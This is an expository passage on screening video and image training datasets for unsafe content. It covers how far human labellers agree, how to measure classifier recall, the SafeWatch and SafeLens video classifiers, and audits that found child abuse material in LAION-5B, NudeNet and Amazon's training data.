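For the trained reviewers in the YouTube study, Jo and colleagues report 88% agreement but a kappa of only 0.37. They attribute the low kappa to the high share of harmful videos (81%), but that share can't fully explain it. If two reviewers each label 81% of videos harmful and agree on 88%, their kappa should be about 0.61. At the same 81% share, a kappa of 0.37 corresponds to agreement of about 81%. The team averaged its results over six groups of reviewers, which may have caused the mismatch.

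Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that also works with more than two labellers, was 0.21 for the crowdworkers and 0.78 for the three runs of GPT-4-Turbo. The model's score measures only how consistent its runs were with each other, so a model that gave the same wrong labels in all three runs would get a perfect score.

People usually agree more about a post's subject than about the speaker's attitude to it. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) examined human labels for 300 posts that TikTok had removed. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political but 0.48 for whether it was intolerant. They applied a common rule of thumb that treats an alpha of at least 0.667 as reliable.

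### Agreement by category

The trained reviewers' agreement also depended on the kind of harm. After the first measurement, the team trained them further and measured again.

| Category | Agreement at first | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Sexual | 78.0% | 95.4% |
| Clickbait | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| Physical | 71.8% | 89.7% |
| Information | 71.1% | 91.4% |
| Hate and harassment | 58.8% | 85.2% |

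These are raw percentages, so they include agreement by chance. If the reviewers had already discussed some of the videos in the second measurement, part of the gain may come from memory. Still, the first column shows the risk of relying on reviewers' counts after only one round of instructions.

Sexual content was also the category on which the three kinds of labeller agreed most often, at 86.1% of videos. In 39% of the videos that crowdworkers labelled harmful, no two of the three workers chose the same category, compared with 1% for the three runs of GPT-4-Turbo. A single reviewer may therefore be enough to confirm nudity, but a builder who wants to remove hate speech should have at least two people check a sample and compare their answers.

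### Newer models

GPT-4-Turbo came out in November 2023 and is long out of date. In a 2026 revision of the companion paper, Jo and colleagues tested three later models on 1,660 of the videos. The last column of the table is the average of the other two, and a labeller who didn't look at the videos would score 50%.

| Labeller | Harmful videos recognized | Harmless videos recognized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
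| Crowdworkers | 79% | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 74% | 63% | 69% |

The two newest models are small, so the results don't show what the best current models can do. They also received only frames and text, while the people had the whole video. But with the trained reviewers as the standard, even a much better model could score 100% only by reproducing their mistakes and their opinions on borderline cases.

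### What the reviewers look for

Reviewers agree more when the questions are narrower. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, professional reviewers answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a video features alcohol. They had 98% precision and 97% recall when a senior colleague checked a sample of their work. That is far better than any result in the YouTube study, but the colleague worked for the same company and may have shared the reviewers' habits.

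Agreement also depends on which videos are chosen. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful teen videos on two Chinese platforms, reports a kappa above 0.90 for every pair of labellers. The researchers picked the videos by careful manual review, which probably left out many of the borderline cases that lower agreement elsewhere.

Readers therefore learn very little from a statement such as "we inspected the data" unless it comes with a written definition of harmful content. A video game stream is harmful under the definition in *MetaHarm*, but a builder looking for pornography and real violence would pass it. Reviewers using either definition could truthfully report that they had checked the video. The LAION-BVD and VidChapters-7M teams both inspected samples of their data, but neither was checking for unsafe content.

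### Why disagreement limits measured recall

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, treat agreement between people as a rough upper limit on how well a model can perform. For each of three countries, two native speakers labelled 100 TikTok videos. The pairs agreed on 80.3% of the 300 videos, with a kappa of 0.54, and settled the other 59 by discussion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.42 against the settled labels. It missed 48 of the 100 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones.

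A kappa of 0.42 looks less bad next to the 0.54 that two people achieved. The 0.54 isn't a strict ceiling for a model, because labels that two people have discussed may be better than either person's first attempt. A model could therefore agree with the discussed labels more often than the two people agreed with each other.

Reviewers' mistakes can also lower a classifier's measured recall, as SafeSearch's did when it served as the answer key, and the effect is larger when unsafe items are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips are unsafe and a perfect classifier flags exactly those. A careful reviewer finds 90 of the 100 but also mislabels 1% of the 9,900 safe clips, which adds 99 false positives. The reviewer's list now has 189 "unsafe" clips, and the classifier flagged 90 of them, so its measured recall is

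90 / 189 ≈ 48%.

The classifier has caught every unsafe clip, but it appears to have missed half of them because safe clips were labelled unsafe. Here too, a second person can check the disagreements, since there are only 109. Builders should do this before lowering a threshold, so that they don't lower it to catch safe clips.

### Three jobs called manual review

People who review a dataset may confirm items that a classifier flagged, check a sample of the items it passed, or label examples to train a classifier. They can measure what the screening missed only by sampling the passed items.

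#### Confirming flagged items

Checking only the flagged items can make a poor filter look good. In an audit of the social network Bluesky, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) first checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's default moderation service had labelled. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels, which on its own would have suggested that the service worked well.

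#### Sampling passed items

The same researchers checked 1,000 random posts, most of which the service had not labelled. They found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, which puts its recall at 22.2%. Bluesky posts are mostly text and images, so that rate doesn't apply to video datasets, but a similar difference between the two checks could easily occur in a video dataset.

The estimate is rough because harmful posts are rare. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that people labelled 2.7% of a random 1,000 Bluesky posts as harmful and the moderation service labelled 0.6%, which gives the same ratio. With a recall estimate based on six posts out of 27, the true value could be anywhere from about 9% to 42%.

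The same paper also selects the 1,000 unflagged posts that most resemble flagged ones, where reviewers are more likely to find harmful posts that the service missed. This is a good way to collect examples of misses, but it can't show how common they are, and it will overlook harmful posts unlike anything the service has flagged.

A weighted random sample avoids that problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, in which a model guides the sampling. Suspicious items are more likely to be selected but count for proportionally less in the result, so a clip ten times as likely to enter the sample as an ordinary one counts a tenth as much. Every clip must have some chance of selection, even those with very low scores.

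User reports are a cheaper but weaker check. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that confirmed reports of harmful items left online give a minimum number of misses, however few people file reports. The removal form for VidChapters-7M could provide the same kind of minimum. A dataset builder who receives no reports has learned almost nothing, because perhaps nobody has watched the harmful videos.

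#### Labelling examples for training

A classifier can learn the mistakes in its training labels, and these can affect every video it screens. A classifier trained on the crowdworkers' labels would have been unlikely to learn what the trained reviewers meant by "harmful".

Jo and Wojcieszak offer the 5,109 videos that all three labelled harmful as a more reliable set. But leaving out the disputed videos also removes many of the hard cases, so a classifier tested only on the agreed videos would probably look better than it is. Ruiz and colleagues recommend testing models separately on questions where people agree and questions where they don't. In their tests, the largest models tended to do best where people agreed, but medium-sized models often came closer to the range of human opinion where people disagreed.

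Jo and Wojcieszak warn against using the videos labelled "harmless" as safe material, because all of them came from a pool chosen for potential harm.

### What it costs

Watching all of LAION-BVD once would take 6,750 person-years, or 20,250 with three people per video, as in the crowdworkers' part of the YouTube study. Watching the 55 million captioned clips once would take about 84 person-years, which is still beyond most research groups.

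Jo and Wojcieszak spent about $6,000 on the crowdworkers and $3,500 on GPT-4-Turbo. Crowdworkers who worked at the median speed earned about $6.50 an hour. Professional reviewers cost more. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, they cost $974 for 1,500 videos, or 65 cents a video, and reviewed at most one minute of each, while the models cost between $25 and $459. At that rate, having professionals review the first minute of each of LAION-BVD's 80 million videos would cost $52 million and leave about nine minutes of the average video unwatched.

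These costs rule out watching every video, but checking a sample is still affordable. Watching 3,000 random LAION-BVD clips takes nine hours, so even with two reviewers it would cost a few hundred dollars at most pay rates.

### Harm to reviewers

The work can also damage reviewers' mental health. *AI vs. Human Moderators* cites a 2023 interview study by Ruth Spence and colleagues as evidence that moderating content harms moderators' well-being. Jo and colleagues point to a lawsuit, reported in 2017, by moderators who had to view child abuse material for Microsoft and said it gave them post-traumatic stress disorder. Neither source shows how common such harm is, and both concern people who moderated content as a job, so the risk for someone who labels videos for a few days may be quite different.

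How much disturbing material a reviewer sees depends on which of the three jobs they do. If 1% of the clips are unsafe, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 unsafe clips. A reviewer who checks 3,000 videos flagged by a filter with 31% precision will see more than 900 unsafe videos.

Research teams use several measures to protect reviewers, but their accounts don't establish how well these work. Jo and Wojcieszak told all participants about the risks and let them withdraw at any time. They also regularly asked the students about their emotional state, workload and breaks, but they don't describe similar conversations with the crowdworkers, who worked remotely for a few dollars. The reviewers for *HarmVideoBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand harmful videos, could pause, skip a video or pass it to someone else. Saffari and Pierri let their labellers work at their own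 pace.

Letting reviewers skip videos can distort the results, because they are most likely to skip the most disturbing ones. If a builder leaves skipped videos out of the count, the estimated share of unsafe material will be too low. Recording why a reviewer skipped a video would help, and a colleague willing to watch it could supply the missing label.

Models can reduce reviewers' exposure to harmful videos by sorting them first, but they don't always process the worst material. In the TikTok study, Gemini's safety system blocked about 1.1% of all the videos and about 4.8% of those from searches for nudity. If a builder sends every blocked video to human reviewers, much of what they watch will be explicit. For a training dataset, it may be better to remove those videos without anyone watching them, since losing 1% of the collection would hardly matter.

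## SafeWatch and SafeLens: classifiers built for whole videos

Programs have to screen most of a large dataset, but a program that rates single frames can't connect one frame with the next. In one surveillance video, a man walks past a parked bicycle, looks around and then drags it away. Most of the frames would look harmless on their own. The video comes from the collection behind SafeWatch, a classifier designed to judge whole videos (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, *SafeWatch*, 2024).

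### Judging a video against a written policy

SafeWatch is a vision-language model, like the one that wrote the captions for LAION-BVD. The user gives it video frames and a policy written in plain English. The standard policy has six categories, each with a few rules. Under "sexual content", for example, the model should flag pornography but allow breastfeeding, art, dancing and sports. The model converts the frames and rules into small units called tokens, works out how they relate, then writes a description of the video, a yes or no for each category, and an explanation.

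In principle, a dataset builder can change what counts as unsafe by editing a sentence in the policy, whereas LAION's CLIP-based classifier would need new training images. The standard policy may well need editing. It flags all war scenes, so it would remove war reporting, and its "hateful content and extremism" category has rules about torture, gore, self-harm and suicide, but none about hate speech.

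Chen and colleagues tested SafeWatch on three subjects outside its training categories. It caught 81.5% of videos unsafe for children, 94.6% of road accidents and all the firearms. Its accuracy fell when they changed the existing rules, from about 72% to 64.5% when they allowed one type of content in each category, and to 64.7% when they only reordered and reworded the policy. A builder who edits the policy should test the classifier again. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that a similar classifier for images fails to recognize kinds of harm outside its training categories, and that researchers lack good tests for new policies.

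### How SafeWatch selects the relevant parts

A long policy and a lot of frames make a vision-language model slow. SafeWatch reduces the work in three ways.

SafeWatch first splits the video into events, using a small network to detect where each one begins, and takes one frame from each event. The test videos average 61 seconds and 7.4 events, which is about one frame every eight seconds. This is better than spacing frames evenly if the network finds the right boundaries, though a single punch could still fall between two sampled frames.

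SafeWatch also processes the rules for each category separately. Ordinary vision-language models can give a rule more or less weight depending on where it appears in the policy. In InternVL2-8B, which Chen and colleagues used as the base for SafeWatch, the correlation between a rule's position and its weight was −0.90, so earlier rules tended to get more weight. SafeWatch treats all categories as if they were in the same position, and the correlation shrank to −0.09.

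Finally, SafeWatch discards most of the picture. InternVL2 turns each frame into 256 tokens, many of which show only a wall or the sky. SafeWatch calculates how relevant token *j* is to policy category *i*:

*r*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ / (*a*₁ⱼ + *a*₂ⱼ + … + *a*ₙⱼ)

Here *a*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly the model connects category *i* with that token, and *n* is the number of categories. SafeWatch keeps the highest-scoring tokens for each category. Chen and colleagues found that it could discard 90% of the tokens and lose less than 1% of its performance, but when it discarded 99%, its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 55.9%.

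SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy on 830 real videos, compared with 43.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 35.0% for Microsoft's moderation service. Microsoft's service scored only 17.4% on violence. About a sixth of the videos in that category were apparently harmless, so a filter that never flagged anything would have scored almost the same.

### SafeLens: a fast stage and a slow one

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLens*, wanted to avoid spending the same effort on every video. They started from Qwen3-VL-2B, which has about a quarter as many parameters as SafeWatch. SafeLens works as follows:

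1. The model receives the policy and between two and 20 frames, at most one per second.
2. A very small classifier, called a probe, uses the model's internal numbers to estimate a probability for each of the six unsafe categories and for "safe".
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts that answer and stops.
4. Otherwise, a second model describes each frame in words. The main model then looks at the frames again, together with these descriptions and the probabilities, and writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

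The first stage is fast because the model doesn't generate any text. On 644 real videos, this stage settled 67.4% of the cases and was correct on 94.9% of those.

The slow stage can correct mistakes caused by missing context. In one example, the model labelled a video sexual based on frames of a woman dancing in a revealing dress. It changed the label to safe when given the written descriptions, which mentioned a dance studio.

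The 0.9 threshold only determines which clips go to the slow stage, so raising it does not make SafeLens stricter. To miss fewer unsafe clips, a builder could remove every clip whose probability of being safe is below, say, 0.95.

#### Choosing 48,337 training clips

SafeWatch's collection has about 2 million videos, of which only 6.05% are public. Nahin and colleagues found wrong labels among the public videos. One video with unproven medical claims was labeled "safe", and another was labeled "sexual" although it had no sexual content.

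To remove such examples, Nahin and colleagues estimated whether each training clip helped or harmed the model. Training on a clip shifts the model's internal settings in some direction. If a training clip shifts them in a similar direction to a validation clip (one set aside for checking), learning from the first should help with the second. They kept a clip if it helped on average with validation clips of its own category and did no harm on average across all categories. This left 48,337 clips, or 2.4% of the full collection.

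The selection improved SafeLens, which averaged 76.7% on generated videos after training on the selected clips, compared with 73.0% after training on the same number of random ones. But the method removed nearly 80% of the violent clips, and Nahin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded clips had correct labels. An unusual violent clip could fail the test because the validation set contained nothing like it.

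Two graduate students then independently labelled 100 of the remaining clips. Their kappa with each other was 0.89, and their kappas with the existing labels were 0.87 and 0.86. This is much better than the 0.37 of the trained reviewers in *MetaHarm*, but the SafeLens selection had probably already removed many borderline clips, which would make agreement easier. A random 100 clips would contain only about five each of abuse, illegal activity and extreme content, too few to check the labels in those categories.

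#### Results by category

Nahin and colleagues used three test sets: 535 AI-generated videos (averaging six seconds), the 644 real videos (averaging a minute), and another 1,004 real videos. They had already used the 644 to choose training clips and settings, so the 1,004 are a fairer test. The table gives the percentage of videos in each category that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Category | SafeLens, generated | GPT-5.4, generated | SafeLens, 1,004 real | GPT-5.4, 1,004 real |
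|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 92.3 | 94.0 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| Abuse | 62.3 | 28.3 | 89.2 | 14.5 |
| Violence | 65.7 | 84.1 | 93.8 | 86.8 |
| Misinformation | 76.4 | 16.4 | 70.2 | 9.7 |
| Illegal activity | 70.5 | 52.6 | 93.0 | 78.9 |
| Extreme content | 89.8 | 47.6 | 61.3 | 10.8 |
| Safe | 79.5 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Average | 76.7 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 54.5 |

For the six unsafe categories, these percentages are recall, counting a video as caught only if the classifier names the right category. If it labels a video of torture as violence instead of extreme content, the table counts a mistake, although a dataset builder would remove the video either way. Recall for screening is therefore at least as high as these figures, and for GPT-5.4 it could be much higher. SafeLens had learned the boundaries between categories from SafeWatch's labels, while GPT-5.4 had only the written policy.

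Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 58.9% on the generated videos, almost the same as GPT-5.4. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so SafeLens's lead over the best commercial models may have shrunk or disappeared.

Some of the results rest on very few videos. Judging by the percentages, the 1,004 real videos probably included only 19 of illegal activity and fewer than 40 each of violence and extreme content. With 19 videos, if the measured recall is 93%, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

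The slow stage mostly helped with categories that matter less here. On the generated videos, it raised recall for misinformation from 52.0% to 76.4% and for abuse from 52.2% to 62.3%. Recall for violence rose only from 64.2% to 65.7%, and recall for sexual content fell slightly, from 93.6% to 92.3%. The share of safe videos that SafeLens wrongly flagged rose from 12.4% to 20.5%. A builder who mainly wants to remove pornography and violence might do better with the fast stage alone.

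### The computing time for 55 million clips

On one Nvidia B200, a high-end chip for AI, the fast stage took about 0.04 seconds per generated video and the slow stage about 5 seconds. The average for SafeLens as a whole was 1.76 seconds, since it sent only about a third of the videos to the slow stage. The slowest model in the comparison was Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. At these speeds, screening LAION-BVD's 55 million captioned clips on one chip would take:

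| Method | Seconds per clip | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens, fast stage only | 0.04 | 25 days |
| SafeLens, both stages | 1.76 | 3.1 years |
| SafeLens, slow stage for every clip | 5.02 | 8.8 years |
| Gemma 4 | 9.52 | 16.6 years |

The work is easy to divide among chips, so with the 14 that Nahin and colleagues had, SafeLens would need about 80 days, and its fast stage alone would need less than two days. Assuming a price of $5 per chip-hour, the whole system would cost about $134,000 and the fast stage about $3,000. By the same calculation, screening all 1.8 billion clips that LAION-BVD could yield would take one chip 100 years with the whole system and 2.3 years with the fast stage alone.

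LAION-BVD's clips average 11 seconds, so they would yield more frames than the generated videos. That should make little difference to the fast stage, which took only 0.05 seconds for real videos averaging a minute. However, the published timings don't list loading and decoding, which could easily take longer than 0.04 seconds per clip. Processing many clips at once should save some time.

Commercial models are slower per request. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 8.2 seconds per real video, compared with 0.41 seconds for SafeLens at a setting that sends fewer videos to its slow stage. But customers can send many requests at once, so for a large dataset price probably matters more than waiting time.

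Hochlehnert and colleagues had already used Qwen3-VL-2B, the model behind SafeLens, to caption every clip in LAION-BVD. When Nahin and colleagues gave this model the policy, it recognized 79.9% of the sexual videos and 59.3% of the violent ones among the 644 real videos, even without extra training, and wrongly flagged only about 5% of the safe ones. It was nearly useless for the other four categories. Still, asking the same model a second question about each clip would have given LAION-BVD rough safety labels for about as much compute as the captions took.

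### Why the scores don't carry over to scraped videos

About three quarters of the videos in the two smaller SafeLens test sets are unsafe. In a scraped dataset the share may be 1% or less, which greatly reduces precision. On the 1,004 real videos, SafeLens caught 90% of unsafe clips and wrongly flagged 9.5% of safe ones. At those rates, 97% of its flags would be correct if three quarters of the clips were unsafe, but only 9% would be correct if 1% were unsafe. In a dataset of 55 million clips, 1% of them unsafe, it would flag 5.2 million safe clips.

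The lower prevalence doesn't by itself change recall, but differences between the unsafe clips could. Chen and colleagues collected many of theirs from Pornhub, gore websites and X, where such material is easy to find and often obvious. The unsafe videos in a collection like LAION-BVD are mostly those that YouTube's moderation missed, perhaps because they are disguised, borderline or very short. A classifier that catches 90% of the unsafe videos from Chen and colleagues' sources could catch a far smaller share of those in LAION-BVD.

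#### Safe examples from moderated platforms

For the harmless examples, Chen and colleagues searched TikTok and YouTube for videos that a classifier might mistake for unsafe ones, such as clips of people dancing in little clothing. They relied on the platforms' moderation to ensure that these videos were safe.

The LAION-BVD team made the same assumption, and it is a particular problem for anyone using the classifier to find what YouTube missed. If an unsafe YouTube video was labeled safe in the training data, the classifier learned to pass videos like it, and if one was labeled safe in the test set, passing it counted as correct. Because safe and unsafe examples often came from different sites, a classifier could also learn to recognize the sites, such as by their watermarks or picture quality.

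#### Labels from other models

Six AI models produced most of SafeWatch's labels through discussion, and a stronger model such as GPT-4o judged when they had reached agreement. People then checked a sample from each batch of 64 similar videos. They rejected 448 of the 3,247 batches. The models relabelled these, and people discarded 106 of them after rejecting them a second time. The remaining batches, which hold roughly 200,000 videos, make up the training and test data. Because people checked only samples, they may not have checked the label of a particular test video. If the models all missed the same kind of harm and the checks did not catch it, a classifier that also misses it would lose no points.

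#### A test on unfamiliar videos

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, tested four newer classifiers on SafeWatch's data and on videos from another source. On SafeWatch's data, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.85 and 0.97. On the other videos, they caught only 8% to 31% of the unsafe ones, and the classifier with the best score on SafeWatch's data had the worst recall. Researchers had made these other videos by turning harmful requests into video. They are quite unlike ordinary YouTube footage, so the percentages don't predict how the classifiers would do on a scraped dataset, but they show that a classifier can score well on familiar material and still miss most unsafe videos of another kind.

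### Sound and long videos

Neither SafeWatch nor SafeLens uses audio, so they could recognize a hateful speech only from subtitles or other on-screen text. In *OmniGuard*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that accepts audio as well as text, images and video. They tested it on speech recordings and videos separately, so their results don't show how well it judges a video together with its soundtrack. For now, a dataset builder can also run a text classifier on the transcripts, as Yang and colleagues did.

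SafeLens's limit of 20 frames also makes it a poor choice for long videos, because the frames from a ten-minute video would be about 30 seconds apart. An 11-second clip gets about one frame per second, so builders should cut long videos into clips before screening them.

### Use in training datasets

Some builders already screen videos with vision-language models, but they use a single loose label, such as Motif-Video's NSFW tag, instead of a written policy. *VicEdit* (2026), which presents a video-editing method, mentions "semantic filtering" to remove unsafe content from its data, which could mean a model like SafeLens or something far more basic.

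Builders may have trouble getting access to SafeWatch. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as closed-source, although Nahin and colleagues were able to test it. A builder who can't get a specialized classifier could give the policy to an open general-purpose model instead. Among the 1,004 real videos, Gemma 4 recognized 94.2% of the sexual ones, more than SafeLens did, but correctly labelled only 59.2% of the violent ones.

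## LAION-5B and later finds: illegal images that filters missed

Researchers aren't allowed to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even as test examples, so dataset builders have relied on CSAM filters that they couldn't properly test. The best-documented failure of such a filter occurred in LAION-5B, an image dataset. It is still a close precedent for the video dataset LAION-BVD, because LAION published both and built them from the same web archive, Common Crawl.

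### The filter before release

Schuhmann and colleagues published LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset has 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image on the web. The team used the images' CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content, but kept other sexual images and labelled them with NSFW scores.

Detecting CSAM is harder than detecting nudity because the person's age may be the only difference between an illegal picture and a legal one. The team also had no lawful test set, so it could not directly estimate how many illegal images its filter missed.

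### Fingerprints of known files

Hash matching finds known illegal files without having to judge what they show. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from each file and looks it up in a list of hashes of the known files. Child protection organizations can share such a list without sharing the pictures. One is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected CSAM in the United States. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, which use them voluntarily.

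#### Exact fingerprints

An exact (cryptographic) hash identifies one particular file. MD5, for example, turns any file into 128 bits, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different result. Two unrelated files have a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of sharing a hash. If a builder compared all 5.85 billion images with a list of 16 million hashes, the chance of an accidental match would be about 3 in 10²². Any false positive would almost certainly come from a mistake in the list.

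Resizing or re-saving a picture creates a file with a new hash, so an exact search will miss the copy even though it looks the same to a person.

#### Perceptual fingerprints

A perceptual hash summarizes what a picture looks like, so similar pictures have similar hashes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA works on this principle. A much simpler perceptual hash shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Re-saving the picture might change two or three of these 64 bits. A matching program counts the bits that differ between two pictures' hashes and reports a match if the count is within a chosen limit, *d*.

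A higher limit finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would match with probability

(C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,*d*)) / 2⁶⁴,

where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64. The table applies this to a billion harmless images and a list of 10 million fingerprints.

| Bits allowed to differ | Harmless images wrongly matched |
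|---|---|
| 0 | None expected |
| 4 | 370 |
| 7 | 380,000 |
| 10 | 95 million |

PhotoDNA uses a longer fingerprint, and the bits of real fingerprints aren't independent, so these numbers don't apply to it. But any perceptual hash has the same trade-off.

Neither kind of hash can find an abuse image that nobody has cataloged, such as a new photo, because no list has an entry for it. Making the matching limit stricter or looser doesn't change this.

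### The Stanford audit

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) examined LAION-5B because companies had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online services. Fortune (2023) reports that the work began with a tip from another researcher, who had become suspicious after seeing keywords in the image descriptions.

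Because checking all 5.85 billion links would have been a huge task, the study focused on those that LAION's own classifier had scored as NSFW, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Thiel then used exact and perceptual hash matching to find known material, and used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates. The researchers did not view the abuse images themselves. They reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed them where possible, IT World Canada reports.

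The study found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. That is one confirmed item per 5.8 million entries. The other 2,218 may also include illegal images, because the organizations couldn't verify every item.

The true number of illegal images was probably higher than 1,008, for at least three reasons. The study largely left out images with low NSFW scores. Some links had probably stopped working by late 2023, although people who had downloaded the images earlier could still have them. Hash matching finds only cataloged material, and the classifiers that searched for the rest make mistakes.

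LAION's NSFW classifier gave scores above 0.95 to most of the images that Thiel detected, so it had classified them as sexual. They remained in the dataset because the team kept legal pornography and the separate filter for illegal content missed them. A user who deleted everything with a score above 0.5 would have removed most of the CSAM that Thiel found without knowing it was there. The audit concentrated on images with high scores, so it can't show how much illegal material had low ones.

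### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication, although the Stanford group had known about the problem for weeks or months. The objection is fair, since an earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner. But 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders had already discussed in public chats the possibility that their datasets contained CSAM.

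On August 30, 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset with 2,236 links to suspected CSAM removed. To find these links, LAION compared hash lists from C3P, the British Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Thiel with its own hashes of the linked images. It had computed its hashes in early 2023 to stop people from tampering with the dataset by replacing the images behind the links, so it could find matches without opening any suspicious links.

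| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, more than the 2,236 links, so some links must have matched more than one list. The C3P and IWF lists together matched at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089, almost half, matched only Thiel's much shorter list. LAION searched for exact matches, while Thiel had also used perceptual hashes and classifiers, which can find altered copies and new material. Some of the links that matched only Thiel's list may be false positives, since it included unconfirmed items.

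#### Is 2,236 the most there could be?

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to child sexual abuse material known to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation, because many of the links are probably dead and LAION didn't check what they led to. It argues that claims of many thousands are therefore wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), for example, had said the dataset probably contained thousands more because Stanford had checked only a subset.

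That extrapolation is weak because Stanford chose the subset most likely to contain illegal images. LAION's argument also goes too far, because its search could miss re-saved copies of known images and could find uncataloged ones only if they were on Thiel's list. The number of illegal images in the original dataset is still unknown.

LAION also removed images that no hash list contained. It dropped images with an NSFW score above 0.95 if their captions contained suspicious keywords, which helped cut about 65 million entries (1.1%). For a second, stricter version, it lowered the score limit to 0.45 and removed about 176 million entries (3.0%). These steps may have removed uncataloged CSAM, but how much is unknown. LAION concludes that current filters alone are not reliable enough and recommends that dataset builders get hash lists from expert organizations.

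#### Cleaning the copies

LAION can't delete the copies that others have made. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary steps to prevent it. These people needed to know what to delete, but publishing the 2,236 links would have created a directory of abuse images. LAION's solution was to have users compare their copy with the cleaned version and delete every entry missing from it. Those entries include tens of millions of other links, which hide the suspected ones. This works only if people with copies make the comparison, and LAION can't force them to.

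### Why researchers can't simply look

Dataset builders can't check for CSAM by having people inspect a random sample, as they can for other content, because opening a link may store an illegal copy on the researcher's computer. Good intentions may not protect the researcher. Legal exceptions differ between countries, so a research group needs legal advice before it starts an audit. It also needs a partner, such as C3P, that can view and verify the material.

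Federal law also requires US companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it. A group that finds a suspicious file therefore shouldn't share it with colleagues for a second opinion, as it might with a violent clip.

Random sampling would be impractical even if it were legal. If 2,236 of the 5.85 billion entries were illegal, a random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly contain none. Auditors would need to sample nearly 8 million images for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They therefore start with suspicious items, as Thiel did, and can't reliably estimate from their results how many illegal images the whole dataset contains.

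### NudeNet: abuse images in a dataset for building filters

Some people who unknowingly downloaded CSAM were trying to build nudity filters. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites that researchers use to train nudity detectors. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them showed victims who had already been identified or were known to C3P.

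That is about one image in a thousand, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough, because NudeNet consists largely of nude pictures and C3P's count includes harmful images that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. C3P combined image matching with manual review but did not search for abuse material it didn't already know about, so the true number could be higher here too.

The NudeNet dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. The site removed the images after C3P sent a notice, but this didn't affect copies people had already downloaded. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 projects it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Researchers who used only the classifier didn't need to download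 the images, so their legal position differs from that of researchers who used the images.

C3P recommends that university ethics boards ask where a project's training data came from. The same question would be sensible for video projects, since a builder could screen every frame with a detector trained on NudeNet without knowing anything about the images in that dataset.

### Amazon: a million alarms and 4,376 confirmed items

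NudeNet and LAION-5B are public, so outsiders could audit them. For private training data, the public depends on what companies disclose. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (January 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, revealed that Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items from its AI training data to NCMEC. Amazon had compared the data with hashes of known CSAM and said it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold".

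In an April letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) reported a final figure of 1,098,047 detections in 2025. It had removed all the detected material before training. Human reviewers then confirmed 4,376 of the detections as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

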